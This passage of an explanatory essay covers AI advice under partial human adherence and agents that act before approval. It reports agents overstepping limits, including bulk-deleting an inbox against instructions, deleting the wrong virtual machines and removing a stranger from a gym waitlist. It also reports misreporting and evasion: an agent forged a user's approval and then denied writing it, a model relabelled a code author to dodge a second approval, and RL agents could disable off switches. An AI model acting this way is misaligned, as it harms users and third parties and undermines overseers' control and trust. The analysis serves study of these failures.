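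The patient may also ignore the advice to delay. If usual practice is to treat at once, advising delay gives an average result of θ(150θ − 50) + (1 − θ)60:

| Adherence rate | Average result once the patient has delayed | Average result of advising delay | Result of advising treatment now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −20 | 44 | 60 |
| 50% | 25 | 42.5 | 60 |
| 70% | 55 | 56.5 | 60 |
| 80% | 70 | 68 | 60 |
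| 90% | 85 | 82.5 | 60 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 60 |

Without advice, all patients are treated immediately and score 60. A planner that assumes full adherence always advises delay, and at an adherence rate of 50% this leaves patients 17.5 points worse off than no advice would. The harm is greatest at an adherence rate of about 37% and shrinks below that because fewer patients act on the advice.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any adherence rate strictly between 0 and 100%, advice that is optimal under full adherence can do worse than no advice by any amount. In their example, the advice is to take a detour that earns a small bonus but passes through a state where the person's usual practice is a lasting mistake. Without the advice, the person never reaches that state, so the mistake does no harm. The researchers compare this to a new treatment that a doctor isn't used to prescribing.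 In one version, the advice does worse than no advice at every adherence rate below 95%.

The best advice changes in steps as adherence falls. In the treatment example, it changes once, at 73%. In general, the full-adherence advice stays optimal down to some threshold, and when adherence is close enough to zero, the system can do no better than recommend usual practice. A system that adjusts its advice to the adherence rate never does worse than usual practice, and its results never get worse as adherence rises, because it could always match its results at lower adherence by recommending usual practice part of the time.

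What people do when they ignore the advice can matter as much as how often they ignore it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet simulated a simple drug-dosing problem with five states of health. Under full adherence, the best policy is a low dose in the two healthiest states and a high dose in the other three. They then varied the dose the patient gets when nobody follows the advice:

| Usual practice | Full-adherence advice is best if adherence is at least | Largest loss from ignoring adherence |
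|---|---|---|
| Always a low dose | 82% | 6.52% |
| Always a medium dose | 51% | 0.97% |
| Always a high dose | 20% | close to 0% |

A low dose is dangerous for a very sick patient, so the planner has to account for it even when most people comply. In a similar simulation of machine maintenance, where the usual practice was never to repair anything, ignoring adherence led to losses of up to 13.34%. These are small, simplified problems, so we can't infer from the percentages how large the losses are in real hospitals or factories.

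A single adherence rate can also be misleading. A rate of 50% might mean that every patient follows half of the instructions, or that half the patients follow all of them and the rest follow none. In the first case, advising delay gives an average score of 42.5. In the second, half the patients score 100 and the others, who get treated at once, score 60. The average is then 80, so delay becomes the better advice. The model's results for random deviations assume that each deviation is independent of the others, which rules out the second case.

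Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that if the system knows only a range for the adherence rate, planning for the lowest plausible value gives the best worst-case result. With a range of 60 to 90%, the system in the treatment example should advise treating now. The rule is cautious, because if every rate in that range were equally likely, advising delay would average 63, compared with 60 for advising treatment now. But if the rate were 60%, advising delay would bring only 48. The range is also hard to narrow, because when the system recommends what the person was going to do anyway, nobody can tell whether they followed the advice.

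### Packing boxes at Alibaba

Adherence matters in the treatment example because one decision affects the next. If each decision stands alone, the model gives the same best advice at every adherence rate, but this assumes people are equally likely to follow any advice. Suppose the best action is worth 10 and people follow advice to take it 40% of the time, while the second best is worth 8 and people follow advice to take it 90% of the time. When people don't follow the advice, they do something worth 5. Recommending the best action then yields an average of 7, while recommending the second best yields 7.7.

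*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Alibaba's standard algorithm gave workers instructions for which items to pack in which box, choosing boxes so as to waste little space. Workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, usually by switching to a larger box, which took extra time. Some did so because they had information the algorithm lacked. Others found the instructions too difficult or too much trouble to follow exactly.

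The new algorithm used machine learning to predict which orders would end up in a larger box than prescribed, then prescribed a larger box for those orders from the start (Miller, 2020, *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*). For two weeks in August and September 2018, Sun and colleagues randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. The experiment covered 782,360 packages and 757 workers.

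Sun and colleagues found that, among the packages the new algorithm targeted, workers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time, compared with 29.5% under the standard algorithm. Average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%. The drop in packing time is the more important result, because a system can always reduce deviations by recommending whatever people were going to do.

The gain across the whole warehouse was probably small. If workers deviated for 5.8% of all packages and 29.5% of the targeted ones, the targeted packages made up at most about a fifth of the total. Overall packing time therefore probably fell by around 1% at most. Even a gain this small matters at Alibaba's scale, and Miller reports a possible saving of more than $2.6 million a year.

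The new algorithm presumably also sent some orders out in boxes that were bigger than necessary, since workers using the standard algorithm did not switch to a larger box for about 70% of the targeted packages. Miller reports that the time saved is worth more than the extra material. Predicting more accurately which orders workers would move to a larger box would reduce this waste.

### When someone else changes the planner's action

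Sun and colleagues built a forecast of human deviations into their algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021) prove in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that some common methods of learning by trial and error never take such deviations into account, so a system will not necessarily learn to allow for them by itself.

They define a *modified-action Markov decision process*, which adds to an ordinary one the probability P_A(a | π, s) that action a actually happens in state s when the planner's policy is π. In an ordinary process, this is the probability that the planner chooses a. Under partial adherence, it is the mixture of advice and usual practice given above. The same framework covers a supervisor who blocks a robot's dangerous moves, or a damaged motor that doesn't carry out the robot's commands.

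Q-learning, one of the best-known methods of learning by trial and error, estimates the value of taking action a in state s as

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

Here R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, γ is a discount on later rewards, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. The method values the next state by the best action available there, however rarely anyone takes it, so the learned policy is optimal for a world in which nobody changes the planner's actions. In the treatment example, the learner correctly learns that skipping the follow-up test is worth −50 and that taking it is worth 100. It then uses the larger number and values delay at 100 (leaving out the discount), even if thousands of patients have skipped the test. More experience won't correct this, because P_A doesn't appear in the equation.

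Other methods do account for the changes. One version of the Sarsa algorithm replaces the maximum with the value of the action actually taken next, so it would value delay at 150θ − 50. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward, also account for the changes.

Langlois and Everitt were mainly concerned with supervised robots, for which it can be an advantage not to account for changes to their actions. A robot that learns how interruptions reduce its reward may learn to prevent them, for example by hiding from its supervisor or disabling its off switch. An adviser needs to know that people may not follow its advice, but the same knowledge could give it a reason to put pressure on them.

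*Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2026) applies this framework to language models that join group discussions. In one task, a group sees four cards, such as D, A, 4 and 7, and must pick the fewest to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. An assistant model tries to get the group to rethink its assumptions without giving away the answer. If it suggests turning over an odd number but doesn't mention that the 4 is useless, the group may turn this good suggestion into the wrong answer of A, 7 and 4.

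Nath and colleagues prove that direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training language models on pairs of better and worse responses, has the same weakness as Q-learning. The resulting model is optimal only if nobody modifies its suggestions. The researchers trained assistants in six ways, using simulated discussions, and tested them with groups of other language models. In one condition, they told the group members to acknowledge the assistant's suggestions but not act on them.

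The best assistant came from a method called FAAF, which compares the same pairs of responses with and without a description of what the group disagrees about. When group members were told not to act on suggestions, groups with this assistant found the right answer 52.6% of the time, compared with 42.8% for groups with the DPO assistant.

These results support the theory only weakly. FAAF was already well ahead of DPO in ordinary discussions, at 48.5% to 41.8%, and the DPO groups did no worse when they were told not to act on the advice. With four of the six assistants, groups got more answers right in that condition. A more detailed score that gives credit for each card fits the theory better, because it fell from 83.1% to 79.4% with DPO and only from 85.1% to 84.4% with FAAF. Nath and colleagues used the modified-action framework to analyse and test the assistants. All the assistants learned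 from discussions in which the simulated participants could ignore suggestions, so the framework did not set FAAF's training apart. No people took part, and a language model told to ignore advice may not behave much like a person who disagrees with it.

### When people are right to ignore the advice

In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, raising the adherence rate never hurts as long as the system adjusts its advice. But they assume that the system has the right facts and goals. In practice, people often deviate because they know something the system doesn't, and their deviations may then correct the system's mistakes.

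Grand-Clément and Pauphilet recognise this possibility. In a variant of their example where neither the system's policy nor the usual practice is optimal, a mixture of the two beats both at any adherence rate between 5% and 100%. They also review field studies in which people's deviations helped. Alibaba's standard algorithm, for instance, had no information on which items could be folded or squashed, so workers sometimes fitted an order into a smaller box than the one it prescribed. The new algorithm predicted only switches to larger boxes, so it left these deviations alone.

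People's judgement isn't always an improvement, though. In a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha, described in the same review, merchants at a car-parts retailer overrode a forecasting tool 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%. Their changes helped with newer products, for which the tool had little data, but hurt with products in decline. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges making bail decisions. They found that 90% of the judges did worse when overriding an algorithm than it would have, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random.

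We can't judge from the adherence rate alone whether people should have followed the advice. We also need to know what happened to those who didn't. Suppose half of the patients who skip the follow-up test do so because they can tell they have recovered, and they score 100 anyway. Skipping the test is then worth 25 on average instead of −50, so delay becomes the better advice once adherence exceeds about 47%, rather than 73%. A planner that counts every deviation as a failure would be too cautious when adherence is between those two rates. Below 47%, a planner that assumes full adherence would still be wrong to recommend delay, even though some patients have good reasons for skipping the test.

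It may be impossible to keep the helpful deviations and get rid of the rest. *Algorithmic Gatekeeping*, a working paper from INSEAD business school, considers people who decide where to send customers in a service system. They can notice things in conversation that never reach the algorithm, but because nobody can verify what they noticed, they can also make decisions that suit themselves. Handing the decision to an algorithm removes both the extra information and the self-serving decisions.

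Amazon has faced this choice in its warehouses. In July 2026, Business Insider reported that some managers were ignoring software that recommends where to station workers. According to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), an internal document said good recommendations were necessary but not sufficient, because without enforcement, manual changes and old habits would undermine even the best model. Another document made enforcement the goal for 2026. According to Shopifreaks, in *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, managers complained that the software overreacted to brief slowdowns and recommended staff cuts that didn't fit conditions on the floor. One manager asked whether the software understood that a tall, heavy worker would be much better at a certain job than a small 67-year-old.

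Amazon disputes the report's premise. It says that the software is in a small pilot, that managers still make the final decisions, and that some of the quoted material comes from an early planning document.

Enforcement would make the assumption of full adherence closer to true, but it would also stop managers from using what they know. According to one of the documents, Amazon can't measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. This is partly right, because once a manager changes a staffing plan, nobody can see how the original would have worked out. But if managers keep the final say, Amazon needs to know how well the warehouse runs when they are free to change the plan. Alibaba's experiment measured this kind of result by randomising the recommendations and letting workers pick a different box.

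## Agents that act before approval is given

Amazon's warehouse software could recommend a staffing plan, but a manager had to carry it out. A language model with access to someone's email, files and accounts can carry out its own plans. That leaves the user to decide whether to let it, and an agent that goes ahead without waiting for an answer treats that decision as already made.

### The deleted inbox

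In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw to sort her email. OpenClaw is an open-source program that lets a language model run commands on a person's computer. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. When Yue connected it to her larger main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails.

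Willison (2026) describes the screenshots Yue posted, which show the agent running commands to delete email in bulk, including a "Nuclear option" that would trash everything older than 15 February unless it was on a list of emails to keep. Yue asked what it was doing and repeatedly tried to stop it from her phone. She finally ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and shut down its processes.

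An agent can act without approval for several reasons that look the same to the person whose email is gone. It may have lost the instruction to wait, read its permission too broadly, or inferred or invented a yes that nobody gave. Each calls for a different remedy. Storing the rule outside the conversation helps an agent that forgets it, but does nothing for one that remembers the rule and thinks it doesn't apply. (Some cases are plain accidents. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wiped a few users' home directories while trying to change a setting for temporary files.)

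The evidence in Yue's case mostly suggests that the agent lost her instruction. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so the software compresses earlier text in long sessions. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue's instruction was lost in this compression. That fits the timing, since the trouble began with the larger inbox. But the loss doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages telling it to stop. Perhaps those messages waited in a queue while the commands ran, which would be a separate fault.

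The agent gave a different explanation. When Yue asked whether it remembered the rule, it replied "Yes, I remember, and I violated it", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). This reply is weak evidence that the agent had the instruction all along and disobeyed it, because Yue's question restated the rule and the agent could "remember" it just by reading the question. A model answers such a question by writing a plausible reply to the text it is given, and an apology is a plausible reply to someone who is upset. A log of the text the model had when it issued the first delete command would be much better evidence.

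### How often agents exceed their authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do things their users haven't authorised. The researchers, from Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, collected 44 real cases and expanded them into 286 tasks in ten areas, including office work, shopping, finance and healthcare.

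Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and one or more actions that go beyond that instruction. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and authorises it to read a forum, but not to post there from the user's account. The agent is technically able to do both, because the test measures whether it stays within its authority when nothing stops it. A simulated user answers questions and refuses unauthorised proposals, but only if the agent asks.

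The researchers tested four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) at two levels of reasoning effort and in three *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools. The agent did something unauthorised in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and harness, and did not correlate with how often the agent completed its task.

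| Comparison | Runs with an unauthorised action | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pressure vs. malicious instructions from outsiders | 23.5% vs. 17.6% | Yes |
| Action causes no direct harm vs. direct harm | 20.8% vs. 17.9% | No |
| Low vs. high reasoning effort | 19.3% vs. 19.1% | No |
| Agent didn't ask the user before finishing vs. did ask | 21.6% vs. 14.0% | Yes |

The ordinary pressures include vague or outdated instructions and a colleague with no authority who says something is fine. Agents may resist malicious instructions better because developers specifically train and test them to do so. The overall result for reasoning effort combines opposite changes in two models. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%.

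The lower rate among agents that asked doesn't prove that asking helped, because more careful agents may both ask more and overstep less. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent overstepped and also asked the user something, it asked its first question only after its first unauthorised action.

Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination. In 24.3% of cases, the agent overstepped at least once in three attempts. If each attempt had an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping, that figure would be about 47%. So particular agents seem to overstep repeatedly in particular situations, rather than at random.

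The researchers built the tasks around situations in which agents had overstepped before, so the 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. In 886 sessions of real work inside Anthropic, a near-final version bypassed safety restrictions 9 times and ignored explicit instructions or required steps 4 times. These counts come from a screening by Claude, which may have missed some cases. Zhang's test could also miss some, since it counts only the unauthorised actions listed for each task. Its runs were also limited to 35 steps, so it would rarely catch failures that build up over a long session, as Yue's apparently did.

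### Permission read too broadly

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes agents that exceeded the permission they had been given. The company simulated its own employees' coding sessions and found that GPT-5.6 Sol took serious unwanted actions more often than its predecessor, though still rarely. OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to overeagerness and partly to the model's assumption that actions are allowed unless "explicitly and unambiguously prohibited".

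In one real session, a user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in the card. The agent couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. Nothing in OpenAI's summary suggests that the agent had forgotten the instruction or imagined a second approval, so the best explanation is that it read the user's approval too broadly.

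The same seems true of a case Vogel (2026) describes in *EqualAI CEO*. An investor asked an AI assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, leaving the investor with a $200 cancellation fee. Finding a table is usually a step towards booking one, so the assistant may have guessed the investor's eventual goal correctly, but the investor had not yet decided to book.

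Newer models may do better. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was authorised to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test in response to an earlier incident, so GPT-6 Astra's result shows that developers can remove a known form of the problem, but it is weaker evidence about forms they haven't thought to test.

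### A yes that nobody gave

An agent can also act on an approval that it wrote itself. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer describes asking Anthropic's coding agent to preview an article and list its five worst typos. The agent found five. It then wrote itself a reply saying that the typos were intentional and "Please deploy", and published the uncorrected draft. When Dwyer asked about this, the agent said that Dwyer had written the message.

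In Dwyer's case, the conversation history is good evidence that the agent invented the approval, because it shows what the agent wrote. The agent's own explanation was again unreliable. It denied writing a message that it had written, whereas Yue's agent confessed to a deliberate violation that may not have happened.

Dwyer (2026) argues in *Claude mixes up who said what* that a model mistaking its own words for the user's is a different problem from hallucination or a lack of permission controls. A rule that the agent must wait for the user's approval won't help if the agent mistakes its own words for that approval. To a language model, a conversation is one long text in which markers show who is speaking. A commenter on a post by Young suggests that the model may misread or break these markers and continue as if it were the user. If so, a button outside the conversation that only the user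 can press would be a safer form of approval than a typed yes.

Models also make the reverse mistake of treating a user's idea as their own. In *XYEval* (2026), agents often did this when a user gave them misleading advice along with their task, and their use of phrases such as "I think" more than doubled. An agent that can't keep track of whose idea something was can't reliably report whether the user asked for it.

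Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 describes a case where the model misrepresented who had done something, apparently on purpose. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log*, a user asked it to merge a code change that needed two approvals because an agent had written it. Mythos 5 used a trick from its saved notes to relabel the user as the author, so that one approval would be enough, but a permission check blocked the attempt. Dwyer's agent seems to have been confused about who had spoken, whereas Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the relabelling would let the user approve the change himself. It tried to avoid the second approval by misstating who wrote the code, not by inventing an approval. Because Mythos 5 wrote its reasoning before it acted, that reasoning is better evidence of intent than a later apology, though it still isn't proof.

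### When a stranger bears the cost

In all of these cases, the user or the user's employer would have borne most of the harm. In August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported a case that harmed someone else. A man named Andrew had asked an OpenClaw agent, running on Claude, to book his gym classes. He was fourth on one waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. According to the ABC report, as recounted in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026), the agent replied that it had removed another customer while testing what it could do. The gym's booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. Andrew moved up one place, and the agent said it couldn't put the other person back.

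Accounts differ slightly on the order of events. Schneier's extract can be read to mean that the agent acted after Andrew's question, in which case it would have mistaken a question about what was possible for a request. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* says that the agent had already cancelled the booking, unprompted. Either way, the agent seems to have read its task too broadly. Neither account mentions a lost instruction or an invented reply, but only the full log could rule these out.

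ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, said the user "didn't explicitly approve" the removal. That is true, but Andrew's approval would not have been enough. He could decide whether to stay on the waiting list, but he had no right to give up somebody else's place. The agent needed permission from the other customer or the gym, and it had no reason to expect it.

The person who loses out this way may never learn why. Vogel cites a public record of 59 incidents involving AI agents since July 2025, in which the median incident took 70 days to come to light. Andrew found out quickly only because his agent told him.

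### Asking less often

An agent that asks about everything is not much use. OpenAI treats needless requests for confirmation as a fault and tests whether agents ask permission when the task is already clear. Frequent requests can also make approval meaningless if people stop reading them.

People sometimes approve actions they shouldn't. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed an agent's actions as it worked approved 96 (40.3%) of the 238 overreaching actions they saw in permission prompts. The experiment doesn't show that tiredness was the reason. Participants may have misunderstood the prompts or trusted the agent too much.

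Vogel recommends making permissions more specific, so that permission to read an inbox doesn't become permission to send email. This may not work if users have to write the rules. In the same experiment, participants who wrote their own permission policies approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. In the first group of 94 participants, these policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than reviewing actions one at a time.

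A simple calculation shows when a question is worth asking. Let q be the probability that the user would want the action, L the loss if the agent takes an unwanted action, d the probability that the user would stop an unwanted action when asked, and c the cost of the question. Asking is worthwhile if

(1 − q) × d × L > c

Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the user would want to delete an email, and that wrongly deleting it would lose the user 100 minutes. If people stop 60% of unwanted actions, roughly as they did in the experiment, asking saves 0.01 × 0.6 × 100 = 0.6 minutes on average. If the question takes the user a minute to answer, it isn't worth asking.

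But suppose the agent wants to delete 200 such emails. Showing the user the whole list saves 120 minutes on average, so asking is well worth it even if the list takes ten minutes to read. An agent that considers each email separately would delete all 200 without asking. If the agent only wants to archive the emails, and a mistake takes two minutes to fix, asking saves just 2.4 minutes and the agent should go ahead.

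This calculation depends on the agent's own estimate of q, which may be too high. It also doesn't apply when the user has said to wait. Yue knew better than the agent how much her email mattered and how much a question would bother her, and she had already decided she wanted to be asked.

An agent can sometimes find out whether an action is authorised without asking anyone. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests whether workplace agents can determine this from company policies and other records. In runs where the action wasn't authorised, agents did something harmful before they had enough evidence to decide 32.8% of the time, compared with 7.2% for GPT-6 Astra. When the four strongest agents gathered enough evidence first in such runs, they made the right decision at least 97% of the time. Those runs may have been easier, but agents can read the policy first without requiring anything from the user.

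An agent can therefore reasonably infer approval when the action is a normal part of what the user asked for and a mistake would be easy to undo and wouldn't harm anyone else. An agent asked to book any table for two at seven doesn't need to ask which restaurant, but it should ask before making a booking with a $200 cancellation fee.

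## How to test for the error and train it out

An agent that guesses whether its user would approve of an action is forecasting another person's decision, as a self-driving car does when it merges. Many studies of such systems measure only the outcome of the whole task, so a bad result could come from a wrong forecast, a plan that ignored a correct forecast, or something unrelated, such as a badly worded message. A more direct test would measure the forecast and the plan separately.

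### Changing only the other person's willingness

No test of this kind seems to be an established benchmark, so this design is only a proposal. An agent has to arrange a talk and wants a particular speaker. The talk is worth 100 if that speaker accepts and nothing if the speaker declines and nobody else is available. The agent can give up 10 to reserve a second speaker, whose talk would be worth 50. The tester changes only how willing the first speaker is and what evidence the agent sees of that willingness.

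The tester then records the agent's stated probability that the first speaker will accept, whether its plan reserves the second speaker, and how much value it loses compared with a planner that knows the true acceptance rate. If the first speaker accepts with probability p, the plan is worth 100p without the reservation and 90p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 50p with it, so reserving the second speaker is worthwhile whenever p is below 80%.

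Suppose the agent says 95% when the true rate is 60%. Its expected Brier score is

0.6 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.95 − 0)² = 0.0015 + 0.361 = 0.3625

A correct forecast of 60% scores 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The agent would have done better to answer 50% every time, which scores 0.25. If it says 95% whatever the evidence and never reserves the second speaker, the results are:

| True chance of a yes | Brier score at 95% | Brier score of a correct forecast | Value without fallback | Value with fallback | Value lost |
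|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7225 | 0.16 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| 40% | 0.5425 | 0.24 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 60% | 0.3625 | 0.24 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| 80% | 0.1825 | 0.16 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 95 | 87.5 | 0 |

An agent might also correctly estimate 60% and still not reserve a fallback. The Brier score alone would miss this error, point prediction. An agent that always reserves a fallback loses 7.5 points when the speaker is 95% likely to accept. Without the rows with willing speakers, the test would reward agents for expecting everyone to refuse.

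If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score equals p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term comes from chance, which no forecaster can avoid, and the second is the forecaster's error. Since the tester sets p, they can calculate the error directly without waiting for any outcomes. With real speakers, the tester would have to estimate p, and even 100 invitations at a true acceptance rate of 60% would leave a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

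The timing of the forecast also matters. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), language models estimated the chance that a coding task would succeed, either after exploring the code but before any attempt, or after reviewing a proposed solution. The early estimates tended to separate successes from failures better, although the models had less information. One suggested explanation is that the models anchor on how plausible a finished solution looks. A finished plan might have the same effect on a forecast about a person, so the tester should ask both before and after the agent writes its plan.

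The simple version leaves out the agent's influence on the speaker's decision. A real speaker is more likely to accept a polite invitation sent three months ahead than a curt one sent on Tuesday for Thursday. A second version could let p depend on the notice and the fee, so that the agent has to predict how the speaker would respond to each offer.

### When the user has to press the buttons

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measures a related problem, which is how much worse an agent does when it has to work through another person. The benchmark simulates a phone company's technical support. The agent can look up the customer's account and switch on roaming, but only the customer can restart the phone or turn off airplane mode. The customer is a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the human in a test or in training.

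In the ordinary setting, which includes a customer, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the 114 tasks on a single attempt, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. The researchers then removed the customer and gave GPT-4.1 and o4-mini control of every tool, including those on the phone, and a written summary of the problem. They report that success was 18% lower for GPT-4.1 and 25% lower for o4-mini with a customer than without one. If these are percentage points, the two models solved about 52% and 67% of the tasks on their own.

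The drop can reflect problems other than assumed compliance. An agent working with a customer has to find out what is on the phone's screen, explain each step and keep track of what the customer has done, and it can fail at any of these even if it doesn't expect too much cooperation. The agent also rarely had to plan for a refusal, because the simulated customer's job was to follow instructions.

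Barres and colleagues varied the customer's personality. One customer was an office administrator who is comfortable with phones, and another was a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered, is baffled by technical terms and shares information only when asked. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. But they did no better with a customer who had no described personality than with the librarian, so the descriptions probably changed something besides how difficult the customer was.

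These scores are all out of date. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* now lists top scores of 99.1%. An agent at that level could gain less than one point by taking over the customer's phone, so guiding this simulated customer is no longer a problem for the best systems. Whether they would do as well with real customers depends on how closely the simulated customer resembles real ones.

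### Simulated users are too easy to please

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, and then had each of 31 language models play the same role. The 165 tasks involved airline bookings and retail orders, and the customer service agent was always GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the easiest one.

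Real customers made the agent work harder than simulated ones did. About 29% of their messages were short, compared with 1% of those from customers simulated by GPT-4o, and 15% were polite, compared with 49%. A simulated customer might begin by giving a name, an email address, an order number and a date, while a real one might just ask for help with a return. When something went wrong, real customers complained, while simulated ones tended to suggest another approach.

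The participants were paid to act out somebody else's problem, so they had little reason to walk away. A real customer who has lost money might be even less patient. The measure of success is also questionable, because it checks only whether the final database matches the expected one. The human customers considered 70.6% of the conversations scored as failures successful, and 33% of those scored as successes only partly successful at best.

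More capable models weren't consistently better at imitating customers, and simple instructions to behave more like a person didn't solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues wrote their findings into the prompt for GPT-5 mini and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other on the same measure.

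Simulated users can be too difficult as well as too easy. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. They were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Changing the model that simulated the user moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, as much as many developers would hope to gain from a new version of the agent.

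A language model instructed to be "60% willing" would therefore probably accept too often as the speaker in the proposed test. It would be safer to draw the answer at random with the chosen probability and use the model only to phrase that answer.

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, controlled their simulated users in a similar way. The users asked for services the agent couldn't provide, went off topic, lost their temper or sent incomplete messages. Separate pieces of software decided when each behaviour occurred. Users whose prompts only described the behaviour were much easier to deal with.

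Digressions hurt performance the most. Qwen3-235B's success in a booking task fell from 77.8% with a cooperative user to 57.3% with one who kept changing the subject. Impatient users made all the models apologise far more, which used up steps they needed to finish the task.

The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on successful conversations. One version learned only from conversations with cooperative users, and the other from a mixture that included all four difficult kinds:

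| Type of user in the test | Trained with cooperative users only | Trained with difficult users too |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Asks for unavailable services | 61.2% | 85.7% |
| Digresses | 83.1% | 87.4% |
| Impatient | 85.1% | 89.6% |
| Sends incomplete messages | 73.0% | 78.4% |
| Average | 78.8% | 86.9% |

Training with difficult users helped with every type, much as practising with weak partners helped the Overcooked agents. But Shim and colleagues made sure that even the difficult users eventually supplied everything the agent needed, regenerating any conversation in which they didn't. The first difficult category requires the agent to say no, but none of the training taught it what to do when the user says no.

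### Training models to bargain

Bargaining is a better setting for that, since either side can refuse and the planner's profit depends on whether the other side accepts. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had models buy and sell everyday goods. The buyer had a private maximum price and the seller a private minimum. Some negotiations had a range of prices that would benefit both sides, while in the rest no price suited both and the right outcome was to walk away. The models made, accepted and rejected offers through fixed commands, so a program could calculate each side's result without interpreting the conversation.

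The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen3, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with a copy of itself. They then bargained with GPT-4.1 and were trained on the results with reinforcement learning. They played each scenario eight times, and the training made them more likely to repeat what they had done in the runs that scored above the average of the eight.

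Imitation taught the models to hold out for better terms. Across both sizes and both roles, their share of the available gains rose by 15 to 40 percentage points, roughly doubling in most cases. Buyers' shares also became more consistent between cheap and expensive items, varying by 7–9 points instead of 15–25. This held even against o3-mini, which was not used in training.

But the models usually reached fewer deals. When the 14-billion-parameter model was selling to GPT-4.1, it closed 97.3% of the possible deals before training and 49.3% after imitation. Before training, it took 39.4% of the gains in the deals it made, or about 38% of all the gains available. After imitation, sellers took between 51 and 68% of the gains in their deals, depending on the item's price. Even at the top of that range, the model would have captured only about 34% of the available gains, less than before training.

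Reinforcement learning restored the deal rate but removed most of the benefit. The same seller now closed 99.0% of possible deals and took 40.2% of the gains, or about 40% overall. On most measures, the fully trained models ended up within 2 points of where they had started.

Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the scoring. Besides points for using the commands correctly and making consistent offers, a model earned its share of the gains from a profitable deal, and 0 for a deal at a loss or no deal. A seller with a minimum of $100 who was offered $90 therefore got the same score for accepting as for refusing. Since some deals earned points and walking away never did, the training pushed the models towards agreement.

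The smaller model's mistakes fit this explanation. When it was selling to o3-mini and no profitable deal was possible, it made a deal anyway in 4.0% of negotiations before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The larger model almost never did so at any stage.

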